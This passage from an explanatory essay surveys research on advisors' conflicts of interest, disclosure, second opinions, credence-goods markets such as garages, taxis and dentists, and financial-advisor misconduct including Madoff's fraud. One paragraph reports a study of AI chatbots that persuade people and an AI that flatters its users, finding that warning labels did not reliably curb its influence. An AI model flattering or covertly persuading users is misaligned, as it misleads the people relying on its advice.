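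One weakness of the coin experiment is that advisors and clients both tended to underestimate the jars' value, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Clients who knew of the conflict were almost exactly right on average ($18.14), but their guesses varied so much that their typical error was larger than that of clients who did not know. The drop in their earnings was also only borderline statistically significant.

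Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Clients had more information than in the first experiment and kept the same advisor throughout. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. On average, advisors recommended about $204,000 when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. A later replication also found that disclosing a conflict made advice more biased, but found little evidence that it made clients' estimates less accurate.

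### When declarations work

In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisors could build a reputation or when clients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020) review these studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and object that they made lying unrealistically obvious. The advisors knew the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside that range had to be a lie, and in one study clients who chose to punish a liar always succeeded. A doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company may sincerely believe that the drug is best, and the patient can't prove otherwise. Most advisors with a conflict of interest are probably more like this doctor than like a deliberate liar.

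Disclosing an interest can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments in which people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it. A patient who hears that the surgeon earns a fee for the operation may not want to deny the surgeon that fee or seem distrustful. Cain and Banker note that this pressure weakens when people can decide out of the advisor's sight, so it is worth going home before deciding.

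Disclosure also hurts honest advisors. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, describe a "disclosure penalty" for advisors who give good advice but must declare a conflict. An engineer whose cousin makes the best pumps may recommend a worse one to avoid that penalty.

Disclosure is most useful when the advisor can avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure helped when advisors could do this. An engineer who would have to tell the manager about a supplier's gifts can refuse them, and then has no reason to favour that supplier. This doesn't work for conflicts the advisor can't avoid, such as having a cousin who works for the supplier.

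Warnings about AI systems have had mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as an AI, even though nearly everyone remembered the label. Telling people the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that even detailed warnings about an AI that flatters its users did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. Barron and Fries likewise found that revealing the advisor's incentives brought the average investor no closer to the truth.

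### What two biased advisors reveal

A second advisor can help even if both advisors are biased. Suppose the engineer and a colleague both know the best size for the new machine, and both want one that is 100 parts an hour too large. They send the manager sealed recommendations, and the manager promises to buy the smaller of the two. If the colleague tells the truth, the engineer gains nothing by exaggerating, because the manager will ignore the larger figure. The same is true for the colleague, so both being honest is an equilibrium.

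However, this equilibrium is fragile. An engineer who adds 100 loses nothing if the colleague is honest, and gets exactly the machine they want if the colleague also adds 100. So both can end up exaggerating without ever discussing it.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that when a principal consults two experts in turn and both are biased in the same direction, asking both is never better than asking the less biased one alone, since the second has little reason to correct the first. Asking both always helps if their biases are opposed. An accountant who wants too small a machine, for example, will gladly point out that the engineer has exaggerated. The manager still won't learn everything if each speaks only once, but may if the engineer can reply to the accountant.

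Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two experts can reveal everything if the decision has more than one part. Suppose the manager must choose the sizes of a machine and a warehouse. The engineer wants too large a machine, the warehouse supervisor wants too large a warehouse, and neither has a stake in the other's subject. The manager can ask each about the other's subject, and neither has a reason to lie. The method can work even if both experts are biased about both parts, as long as their biases don't point in the same or exactly opposite directions. The manager then asks each expert about a combination of the two sizes on which that expert's interests agree with the manager's.

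Both experts must know the facts, however, so a warehouse supervisor who knows nothing about machines would not help. The manager must also know both experts' biases. The method fails if the two experts agree to support each other's exaggerations.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

Homeowners rarely know how biased a roofer is, and usually just ask whether a second one agrees with the first. Suppose 5% of houses like yours need a new roof, and honest roofers recommend one only for those. As in the earlier example, exploiters recommend one for 50% of houses, including all that need it. If 5% of roofers are exploiters, one recommendation means there is a 69% chance that you need a new roof. A second recommendation raises this to 99%, unless the second roofer just repeats what the first said.

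If half of all roofers are exploiters, one recommendation for a new roof means only an 18% chance that you need it, and two independent recommendations mean a 48% chance. Two roofers can both recommend a roof you don't need without knowing each other, because they both make money from selling roofs. Honest advisors can also make the same mistake, for example if they learned from the same outdated textbook.

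A surveyor who doesn't sell roofs would be a better choice, and a rival with the opposite interest might be too. But competition isn't always enough. In Kurvers and colleagues' experiments, the dishonest adviser won clients by contradicting an honest one.

### Rivals who contradict each other

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested advisors with opposite interests. The 192 students played thirty rounds in groups of three. Each round, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to 0, and showed it to two advisors. A decision-maker guessed whether it was positive or negative, earning 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. One advisor always earned 800 points more if the guess was "positive", and the other if it was "negative". Advisors could misreport the number but lost about 8.3 points for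 each unit by which their report differed from it. Both advisors reported in half of the sessions, and only the one who wanted "positive" reported in the rest.

In theory, one biased advisor is enough here, because false claims lose the advisor more points than true ones. The advisor can't fool a decision-maker who guesses "positive" only when the report is at least 96. Reporting 96 when the number is 0 or less loses the advisor at least 800 points, the most the lie could gain. If the number is 10, the advisor still has to exaggerate, but reporting 96 loses only 717 points, so it is worthwhile.

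Real decision-makers accepted much lower reports. They guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one advisor and 74.0% with two, an insignificant difference. When both advisors reported a number with the same sign, 95% of guesses were correct, because one of the two was usually admitting something against their own interest. When the signs differed, only 49% were correct, no better than chance. These figures imply that the advisors contradicted each other in nearly half of the rounds. Together they also spent twice as much on misreporting as a single advisor did.

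Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, adding a second expert did not improve decisions about a single quantity in two experiments, but two experts conveyed more information than one in a test of Battaglini's idea that used a decision with several parts.

Unlike the students, who had to guess in every round, a homeowner whose roofers contradict each other can often wait or pay for a closer inspection. Competition also helped more in Barron and Fries's experiment, where advisors made less biased claims when they knew the investor would also see a rival story that fitted the facts well.

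### Advisors who expect you to ask an AI

An advisor who can predict the second opinion can adjust their advice in advance to account for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor whose client may also consult an AI assistant. The advisor can ask a widely available AI the same question and see roughly what it will tell the client, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

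Suppose a client wants to value a building that is worth £100,000. The client guesses £100,000, the AI estimates £80,000, and the client averages all the estimates they have, including their own. An honest advisor who knows that the client will ask the AI should say £120,000, so that the three figures average £100,000. If the client asks the AI only half the time, the advisor does best to say about £106,000. A client who asks the AI then ends up about £4,600 too low, and one who doesn't ends up about £3,100 too high. Clients who never use the AI get a worse answer because the advisor is allowing for those who do.

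An exploiter can use the same method. If the advisor wants the client to pay £110,000 and knows that the client always asks the AI, he can say £150,000 so that the average is £110,000. Always getting a second opinion therefore does not protect this client. In this example, the advisor has the least control over the result when the client asks the AI about 60% of the time. The advisor also loses control if the AI's answer is hard to predict.

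This result depends on clients giving each opinion the same weight however far apart the opinions are. A client who heard £150,000 from the advisor and £80,000 from the AI would probably want to know why they differed, and might stop trusting one of them. The exploiter's method therefore works best when it needs only a small exaggeration.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 participants forecast figures for a city government, such as the number of applications for a grant. Participants made a first forecast, saw advice labelled as coming from the organisation's AI, a personal AI or both, and then made a final forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand. When participants saw advice from both AIs, they gave about 35% of the weight to their own first forecast, 37% to the organisation's AI and 28% to the personal AI. Final forecasts were off by an average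 of 24.9 when the organisation's AI offset the personal AI's error and 30.3 when it didn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it 51% of the time with a four-character code and 25% of the time with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 never saw it in these rounds, and three saw it every time. An exploiter who can tell which clients never ask anyone else can ignore the possibility of a second opinion when advising them.

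## What do markets for expert services show?

A driver who pays for new brakes can tell that the car stops, but not whether the old brakes would have lasted another year. Economists call such a service a credence good, because buyers can't judge whether it was what they needed even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, extending Phillip Nelson's distinction between goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them, such as clothes, and goods they can judge only by using them, such as wine.

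*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways a seller can cheat a buyer who doesn't know what they need. A mechanic overtreats a car by replacing more parts than necessary, undertreats it by charging for too little work to fix the fault, and overcharges by billing for a new filter but leaving the old one in. Undertreatment is the easiest to notice, because the car still doesn't work.

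### Two rules that should protect the customer

In a 2006 theoretical paper, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer found that either of two rules can make such a market work. Under liability, the seller has to solve the customer's problem. Under verifiability, the customer can see what the seller did, so the seller can't bill for anything else.

Suppose a car is equally likely to have a minor or a major fault, and fixing it is worth 10 to the owner. A minor repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only minor faults, while a major repair costs 6 and fixes both kinds. The garage announces a whole-number price for each repair, and the owner then decides whether to come. If the owner stays away, the owner and the garage each get 1.6.

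With neither rule, a selfish garage always does the minor repair and bills for the major one. The minor repair works half the time, so the owner will pay at most 3. At that price the garage earns only 1, so it does better turning the customer away, and there is no trade.

Under liability, the garage fixes every car as cheaply as it can and bills every owner for a major repair. If it charges 8, the owner gains 2 from each visit. Half of the bills are false, but the owner knows the price in advance and always gets a working car.

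Verifiability works only if the garage's prices give it the same profit on either repair. If it charges 6 for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, it earns 4 on either and gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. The owner pays 8 on average and can trust the diagnosis without understanding it. If the prices were 6 and 8, the garage would earn 4 on minor repairs and only 2 on major ones, and would be tempted to do a minor repair when the car needed a major one.

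### What sellers did in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, who traded for sixteen rounds with the payoffs above.

| Rule | Customers who traded | Share of the possible gains achieved | Customers with a major problem who got the minor service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Not possible |
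| Both | 82% | 81% | Not possible |

Liability worked as the theory predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference. Sellers under verifiability chose prices that made each service equally profitable only about 4% of the time. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would divide the gains equally between an honest seller and the customer but let a seller earn more by doing too little.

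Equal profits did not guarantee good advice either. Sellers who set prices that earned them the same profit from either service gave the major one to 40% of the customers who needed only the minor one. Dulleck and colleagues think many of these sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either service, while a customer with a minor problem gains 6 from the minor service and 2 from the major one. A seller who resents the difference can remove it by providing the major service unnecessarily, without losing any profit.

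Other sellers were more honest than the theory predicted. With neither rule in force, 27% of them provided the right service in every round, which helps explain why the market didn't collapse. But customers in that market earned an average of 1.00 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer had suggested asking mechanics to put the replaced parts in the boot of the car. After the experiment, Dulleck and colleagues withdrew this as a remedy for the market's problems. An old filter in the boot shows that the mechanic replaced it, but not that it needed replacing.

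### Reputation and competition

In some sessions, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. When neither rule applied, this raised the share of customers who traded from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. However, customers with major problems were treated no better, and 56% of them still received only the minor service.

Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had found much larger benefits from reputation in experiments where cheating was always detected. In a market for credence goods, by contrast, a seller who gives every customer the minor service goes undetected whenever the problem is minor.

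*The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021) shows how sellers adapt when customers can punish only the lies they discover. A project manager sees three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star, and tells an investor how many stars there are. If the investor invests, the computer draws one of the cards, and a star means success. A manager who claims three stars but has none is certain to be caught, because whichever card is drawn will be blank. If the manager has one star and claims two, the draw cannot expose the lie, since both a star and a blank fit the claim.

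When managers met a new investor each round, nearly all who lied told at least some lies that the draw could expose. When they kept the same investor throughout, investors disciplined them for the lies they could check, and such lies became rare. Lies that no draw could expose were as common as with new investors.

Competition mainly affected prices. When customers in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues could choose among four sellers, prices fell by about two points. Under liability, this raised customers' earnings from 2.12 to 4.56 per round. With neither rule, competition led more customers to trade, but sellers gave the minor service to 73% of those with major problems. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Customers can compare prices much more easily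 than diagnoses, so a seller who saves money on the work can attract them with a lower price.

Liability is harder to enforce outside the laboratory. A court can't verify whether a patient is still in pain, and the patient may not have followed the doctor's instructions. Sellers in the experiment also knew what each customer needed, whereas a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and afraid of a lawsuit may order extra treatment to be safe.

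*Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 576 people. Sellers provided the right service less often when their diagnosis was 70% reliable than when it was perfect, and customers were less willing to trade. Insurance also made the right service less common, because customers no longer paid for each treatment themselves. But it led more of them to seek treatment, and its overall effect was positive.

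### Passengers who don't know the way

Field experiments can show whether real experts behave like the students. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on sixteen routes in Athens. On some rides they acted as locals and only named their destination in Greek. On others they added that they didn't know the city, either in Greek or in English. Speaking English suggested that they didn't know the Greek fare rules either.

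Drivers hardly ever took the locals on detours, while the detours for both kinds of stranger were about twice as long on average. About one in five of the apparent foreigners paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about one in twenty of the other passengers. Drivers thus matched the form of cheating to what the passenger didn't know. A Greek visitor could not recognise a detour but would have noticed a false surcharge. Most drivers, however, were honest with everyone.

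In *Don't get taken for a ride*, Balafoutas (2013) advises customers to seem informed, for example by using technical terms at the garage or mentioning a fictitious doctor in the family. This bluff stops working once the expert asks a question. A navigation app protects a taxi passenger better because it shows a detour as it happens.

### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent the same healthy-looking patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same x-ray. He had slight decay in the enamel of one tooth, which did not need a filling according to Swiss guidelines and four independent dentists. Fifty dentists recommended at least one filling, and some recommended as many as six. Together they named at least 13 different teeth. The average estimate for the unnecessary work was 535 Swiss francs, or about $550.

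Dentists with free appointments were more likely to recommend fillings, and each extra day's wait for an appointment reduced the chance by more than a percentage point. This suggests that some dentists recommended fillings to use their free appointments, although others may have misread the x-ray, and bad dentists may also have fewer patients. Rasch and Waibel similarly found that garages have more incentive to overcharge when they are in financial trouble or care little about their reputation.

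Swiss dentists must display their price level, but about 60% of the practices studied did not. Those that did recommended fewer unnecessary fillings. A patient can't judge whether a filling is needed but can see whether there is a price list on the wall, so following a simple rule may be a useful sign of honesty. This sign would become less useful if patients relied on it, because any dentist can put up a list.

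The patient told some of the dentists that he had also sent his x-ray to an internet service and was curious whether the diagnoses would agree. This had no significant effect on their recommendations. A dentist who recommends a needless filling can defend it as a difference of opinion, so a second diagnosis is not much of a threat.

Getting the second diagnosis would have helped. If dentists err independently, the chance that two both recommend a needless filling is about 8%, compared with 28% for one. The chance that both name the same tooth is lower still, so a patient learns more by not telling the second dentist which tooth the first one chose.

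### When knowledge helps, and when a separate seller does

Gottschalk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students with identical flu-like complaints visited doctors in Chinese hospitals. The doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of ordinary patients but only 39% of those who showed they knew antibiotics were often inappropriate. This knowledge applies to any patient with flu, whereas the dental patient could not have learned from general reading whether his own tooth needed a filling.

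Expertise seems to help even with complicated decisions. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study which found that an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier or more cautious about surgery, so this doesn't prove that surgeons exploited everybody else.

A patient without medical knowledge can sometimes remove the doctor's reason to exploit them. In another experiment in Chinese hospitals, which Gottschalk and colleagues also describe, doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors would receive a share of the money. They received nothing if the patient planned to buy the drugs elsewhere. Such a patient can tell the doctor that they plan to do so, and the doctor can still give the same advice for honest reasons.

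### Financial advisors after misconduct

The theory of dismissal assumes that an advisor who is caught loses something valuable. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, tested this with the records of about 1.2 million US financial advisors from 2005 to 2015. They counted as misconduct customer disputes that the advisor's side lost or settled, regulatory and criminal penalties, and departures after allegations. About 7% of advisors had a record of misconduct, and each year about 0.6% acquired a new entry. The median settlement was $40,000.

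The table shows what happened to advisors in the year after misconduct.

| What the advisor did next | After misconduct | Without recent misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| Joined another firm | 21% | 10% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Individual firms were fairly strict, since 48% of offenders left within a year, compared with 19% of other advisors. But 44% of the offenders who left found another job in the industry within a year, close to the 52% for other advisors who left. Their new employers were smaller, paid almost $15,000 a year less and employed more people with misconduct records. Firms with many offenders were also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence, which made them attractive to advisors who might offend again.

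These rates imply a weak deterrent. Suppose every offence came to light, and an advisor who left the industry earned nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risk of having to leave would deter only offences worth up to about 0.9 of a year's pay. Expelling every offender would deter offences worth up to 4.5 years' pay. Lower pay at the next firm adds to the penalty, but many offences never come to light, which weakens the deterrent.

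Misconduct was also concentrated among relatively few people. Of the advisors with a record, 27% had offended more than once, whereas about 2% would have done so if offences were spread randomly among advisors. By contrast, more than half of all physicians in the United States have faced a malpractice claim, so a single claim against a doctor is much weaker evidence than a misconduct record is against a financial advisor.

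Clients can look up these records, and doing so is worthwhile because an advisor with a record is about five times as likely as the average advisor to offend in a given year. But such advisors are only about 7% of the total, so roughly two thirds of new misconduct comes from advisors whose records were clean.

Many clients seem not to check advisors' misconduct records. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with more retired people and fewer graduates. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know the records exist, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed ones. In 2015, almost one in five advisors at one large firm had a record, compared with about one in 36 at another.

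Harmful advice that breaks no rule doesn't appear in these figures. A client who ends up in a legal but expensive fund may have no grounds to complain. Egan and colleagues cite several studies on how advisors steer clients towards worse products without committing misconduct, including a 2012 field experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent mystery clients to financial advisors.

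### Commissions that rise with the risk of detection

Better detection should deter misconduct, but the company that profits from bad advice can respond by paying advisors more. Gervais and Thanassoulis (2025), in *Ethics and Trust in the Market for Financial Advisors*, model a specialised fund that suits only some clients and pays a commission to advisors who recommend it. Ethical advisors recommend it only to those clients, while opportunists recommend it to anyone if the commission is worth the risk. When an unsuitable investment loses money, the regulator may put the advisor's misconduct on a public record. Clients pay more for advisors with clean records, so young advisors have a reason to avoid misconduct.

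Suppose the fund suits 20% of clients, 75% of advisors are ethical, and advisors care equally about the two halves of their careers. In the model, the commission depends on how often a loss from an unsuitable investment leads to a public record.

| Chance that such a loss leads to a record | Commission as a share of the client's fee | Young opportunists who cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | All |
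| 50% | 16% | All |
| 75% | 24% | All |
| Above 77% | Almost nothing | Almost none |

Raising the regulator's success rate from 25% to 50% would double the number of offenders with a record but leave the amount of bad advice unchanged. Above 77%, the fund would have to pay young advisors so much to corrupt them that it would stop trying. Older opportunists would still cheat for a tiny commission, because they have no future pay to protect.

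In a version of the model with three career stages, opportunists are never more honest later in their careers than at the start. Gervais and Thanassoulis regard the high rate of repeat offending as strong support for this prediction, but repeat offending would also be common if some advisors were dishonest throughout their careers. Egan and colleagues found that each extra year of experience raised the yearly chance of misconduct by less than 0.01 percentage points, so experience by itself is little reason for suspicion.

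A more direct remedy is to ban commissions, as the United Kingdom has done. Gervais and Thanassoulis report an argument that the ban explains why 92% of new retail investment there goes into passive funds, which track a market and usually charge low fees. In Luxembourg, which has no such ban, 89% of retail investment has gone into actively managed funds. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the ban achieved.

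In the model, a ban makes society worse off because opportunists no longer bother to arrange the specialised fund for clients who need it. This result counts an unnecessary fee as harmless to society because the fund gains what the client loses, even though the client is worse off. Gervais and Thanassoulis also accept that a ban could be beneficial if unsuitable investments destroyed value as well as transferring it.

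### Madoff's perfect results

Checking for past misconduct won't expose an advisor nobody has caught, and a record of good results can mislead clients if the advisor invents it. For many years, clients of the New York financier Bernard Madoff received statements showing steady gains, and got their money when they asked for it. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier clients with money from later ones, until it collapsed in 2008.

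Sobel's enemy builds trust by giving advice that really helps, whereas Madoff built it by sending clients statements that showed fictitious gains. Successful withdrawals seemed to confirm the statements, but a Ponzi scheme can pay any client who wants to leave as long as enough others are joining.

Results that are too steady can be evidence of fraud. Suppose an honest manager loses money in one month out of four, independently of the other months. The chance that this manager goes two years without a losing month is about 0.1%. A manager who makes up the figures can produce such a record at will, so the record multiplies the odds of fraud by about 1,000. If one manager in 10,000 is a fraud of this kind, the record raises the probability of fraud to about 9%. Some honest strategies do produce steady returns, so a real client should adjust these probabilities to the kind of investment.

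A client could learn more by asking an independent bank to confirm that it holds the investments. A similar request to a bank exposed Rita Crundwell in Dixon. These checks don't require any ability to judge financial advice, but they do require a source of information that the advisor doesn't control.

The damage spread far beyond Madoff's own clients. Tergiman and Villeval cite estimates by Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker that the direct losses were about $17 billion, while the loss of trust led investors to withhold or withdraw about $430 billion from risky assets, roughly 25 times as much. Many honest advisors presumably lost business. Madoff's fraud was weak evidence against an advisor who had no connection to him and whose clients' money was held by an independent bank, but clients who didn't know how to check this had some reason to leave anyway.
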